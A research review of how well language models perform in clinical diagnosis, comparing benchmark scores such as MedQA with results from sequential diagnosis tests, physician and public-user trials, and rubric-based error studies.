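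In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters in which the test-taker had to gather the findings. A language model acting as gatekeeper held the full case and revealed a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. If the test-taker ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test would not help. Another model judged the final diagnosis, and the software added up the cost of visits and tests.

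| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9 | 2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5 | 7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system in which a model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks for mistakes.

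In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The model had the same medical knowledge both times, so the better result came from better questions. An exam that supplies all the findings at once would not have shown this difference.

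The physicians' 19.9% looks worse than it should. They were generalists, most of them in primary care, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and other outside sources. In practice, they would have looked things up or referred many of these patients to a specialist. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, but this doesn't explain the gap between them and the models, because the models tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

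The gatekeeper also answered in clinical language, whereas a real patient may misunderstand the question, leave something out or be too embarrassed to mention the hand sanitiser.

Models did less well in *MentalHospital* (2026), which tested 12 of them, along with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees, in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. Experts also received better ratings for professional interviewing, at 4.25 against 3.72 for the best model.

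The best models did receive higher ratings than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96). A model can evidently write a sound treatment plan even if it is worse than a trainee at parts of the consultation that the plan should be based on.

### Working with a person

Goh and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether GPT-4 helps doctors. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to two equal groups. Both groups could use the usual resources, but only one could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work on up to six cases.

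The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. The estimated difference of 2 points has a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, explains that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 did on its own.

Some of the physicians may have written poor prompts, since 9 of the 25 had used the chatbot at most once before. Others may have held on to a first impression when GPT-4 correctly contradicted it. The trial tested neither explanation. Its result applies to physicians who receive a general chatbot with little training. A system designed to challenge their first impressions might help more.

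The problem was more serious when members of the public used the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

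The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Command R+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model, while talking with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The first drop came largely from participants not telling the models things a doctor would have asked about. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

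The second drop happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had little basis for choosing among them. The advice could also depend on trivial differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other the correct advice to seek emergency care.

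The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used models. The groups did not differ significantly in judging how urgently to act, and only about 43% of all answers to that question were right. The models alone had averaged 56.3% on it and had done much better at naming conditions.

These participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill. The study ran in 2024, before reasoning models were common, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

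Having a model play the patient can save the expense of human participants, but good results from these simulations are weak evidence about real consultations. When Bean and colleagues used simulated patients in the same scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, much better than people did. The simulated results also hardly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with.

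### Acting safely

Peter Brodeur told eWeek that a model might name the right disease and also suggest unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk (*OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*). This is a concern because, in the sequential diagnosis benchmark, o3 on its own ran up more than twice the physicians' costs. Every patient in that benchmark was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a model would find disease in a healthy person.

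*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) looked for dangerous omissions in models' answers. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and listed what a good answer to each should contain, weighting each point from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each met 32.4% of the critical criteria, and Claude Opus 4.7 met 41.7%. All three met at least 80% of the trivial criteria.

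One scenario concerned a pregnant woman with preeclampsia and severe asthma. Labetalol is a standard drug for the high blood pressure but can narrow the airways. The models simply ruled it out, when the clinicians wanted them to assess the asthma and weigh the two risks. In another, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models still kept to the admission diagnosis of heart failure.

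Ismail and colleagues conclude that models fail most often on the criteria that matter most, but their data support this only weakly. There were only ten trivial criteria, and the models did about as badly on criteria of medium weight as on critical ones. The preeclampsia scenario accounted for 33 of the 55 critical points that every model missed. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, and no physicians took the test. The examples are more informative than the percentages because they show current models missing the kind of contradictory detail that earlier models also missed.

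A larger test shows more clearly where the errors occur. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Med Evidence Bench, which uses 365 real laboratory reports, mostly without stating what was wrong with the patient. They divided the expected answers into steps and scored the models on each. On average, the models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information, 39% for calculations, 17% for finding the medical evidence that applied, and 16% for recommendations.

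The models did avoid most of the dangerous errors that the physicians had listed, averaging 95.5%. This is encouraging, but a vague answer can avoid every listed error and still leave the patient without the right treatment. The score for finding evidence was low partly because an answer had to name a supporting source to earn those points. Longer answers also tended to score higher. No physicians took this test either, so the percentages can't show whether the models did worse than a doctor would.

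### Do the best exam-takers do best elsewhere?

A benchmark whose scores are too high can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. MedQA can no longer do this for the leading models, but it might still separate models that are far apart. o1-preview scored well above OpenAI's earlier models on MedQA, and it also beat earlier models in Brodeur and colleagues' tests.

Med Evidence Bench includes 319 exam-like multiple-choice questions on medical guidelines. All ten models answered between 311 and 318 of them correctly. Their scores ranged from 29% to 66% on clinical scenarios that state the problem and supply the necessary facts, and from 18% to 45% on laboratory reports. Models with nearly equal knowledge of the guidelines could therefore differ by a factor of two in applying it.

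The models' ranking also changed between the two kinds of open-ended task. The system from OpenEvidence, a medical search company, came seventh on the scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. The rank correlation was 0.19, but with only ten models its confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reversal to strong agreement.

*Medmarks* allows a similar comparison. It has 19 benchmarks with answers that software can check, including MedQA, and a separate group of open-ended tasks that other models grade. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the checkable benchmarks and eighth on the open-ended tasks, while GPT-5.2 ranked fifth and first. Eight models appear in both the top twelve of the first group and the published results for the second, and the correlation between their two sets of ranks is about −0.14, which is practically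 no relation. These are all strong models, and a comparison that included many weak ones would probably show more agreement. MedQA is only one of the 19 benchmarks, so this is indirect evidence about it.

Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the study's ten scenarios, then compared each model's scores with how well participants had done using it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

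On this evidence, a very low MedQA score would be a reason to doubt a model, but high scores are little help in choosing between good models for clinical use.

### Trials with patients

Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time they receive care. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights (2026) that the team was "in no way" advocating that AI replace physicians, and that the results showed that such trials are feasible. The randomised trials by Goh and by Bean measured answers about written scenarios, so they could not show whether anyone recovered sooner or came to harm.

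AI has advanced further in medical imaging. Reason cites a Swedish study, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, which suggests that AI-assisted mammograms could detect breast cancer better. But a system that reads mammograms is a different kind of tool, so its results don't show whether a language model's exam score predicts its clinical performance.

A trial could randomly assign clinics to work with or without a language model and count missed serious illnesses, unnecessary procedures, complications and deaths. If doctors missed a serious illness in 5% of patients and the model reduced this to 4%, a trial that assigned individual patients would need about 6,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial that assigned whole clinics would need more.

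Such a trial would show whether one model helps patients, but not whether its exam score had predicted this. Testing the prediction would require many models with different scores. Researchers could run them on the records of incoming patients without showing anyone the advice, then compare it with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. If exam scores and the accuracy of the advice had a rank correlation of 0.5, about 17 models would be enough to distinguish it from zero. These runs would put no patient at risk, but they would leave out the conversations in which Bean and colleagues' participants lost most of the benefit. The most promising models would therefore still need a trial with people.
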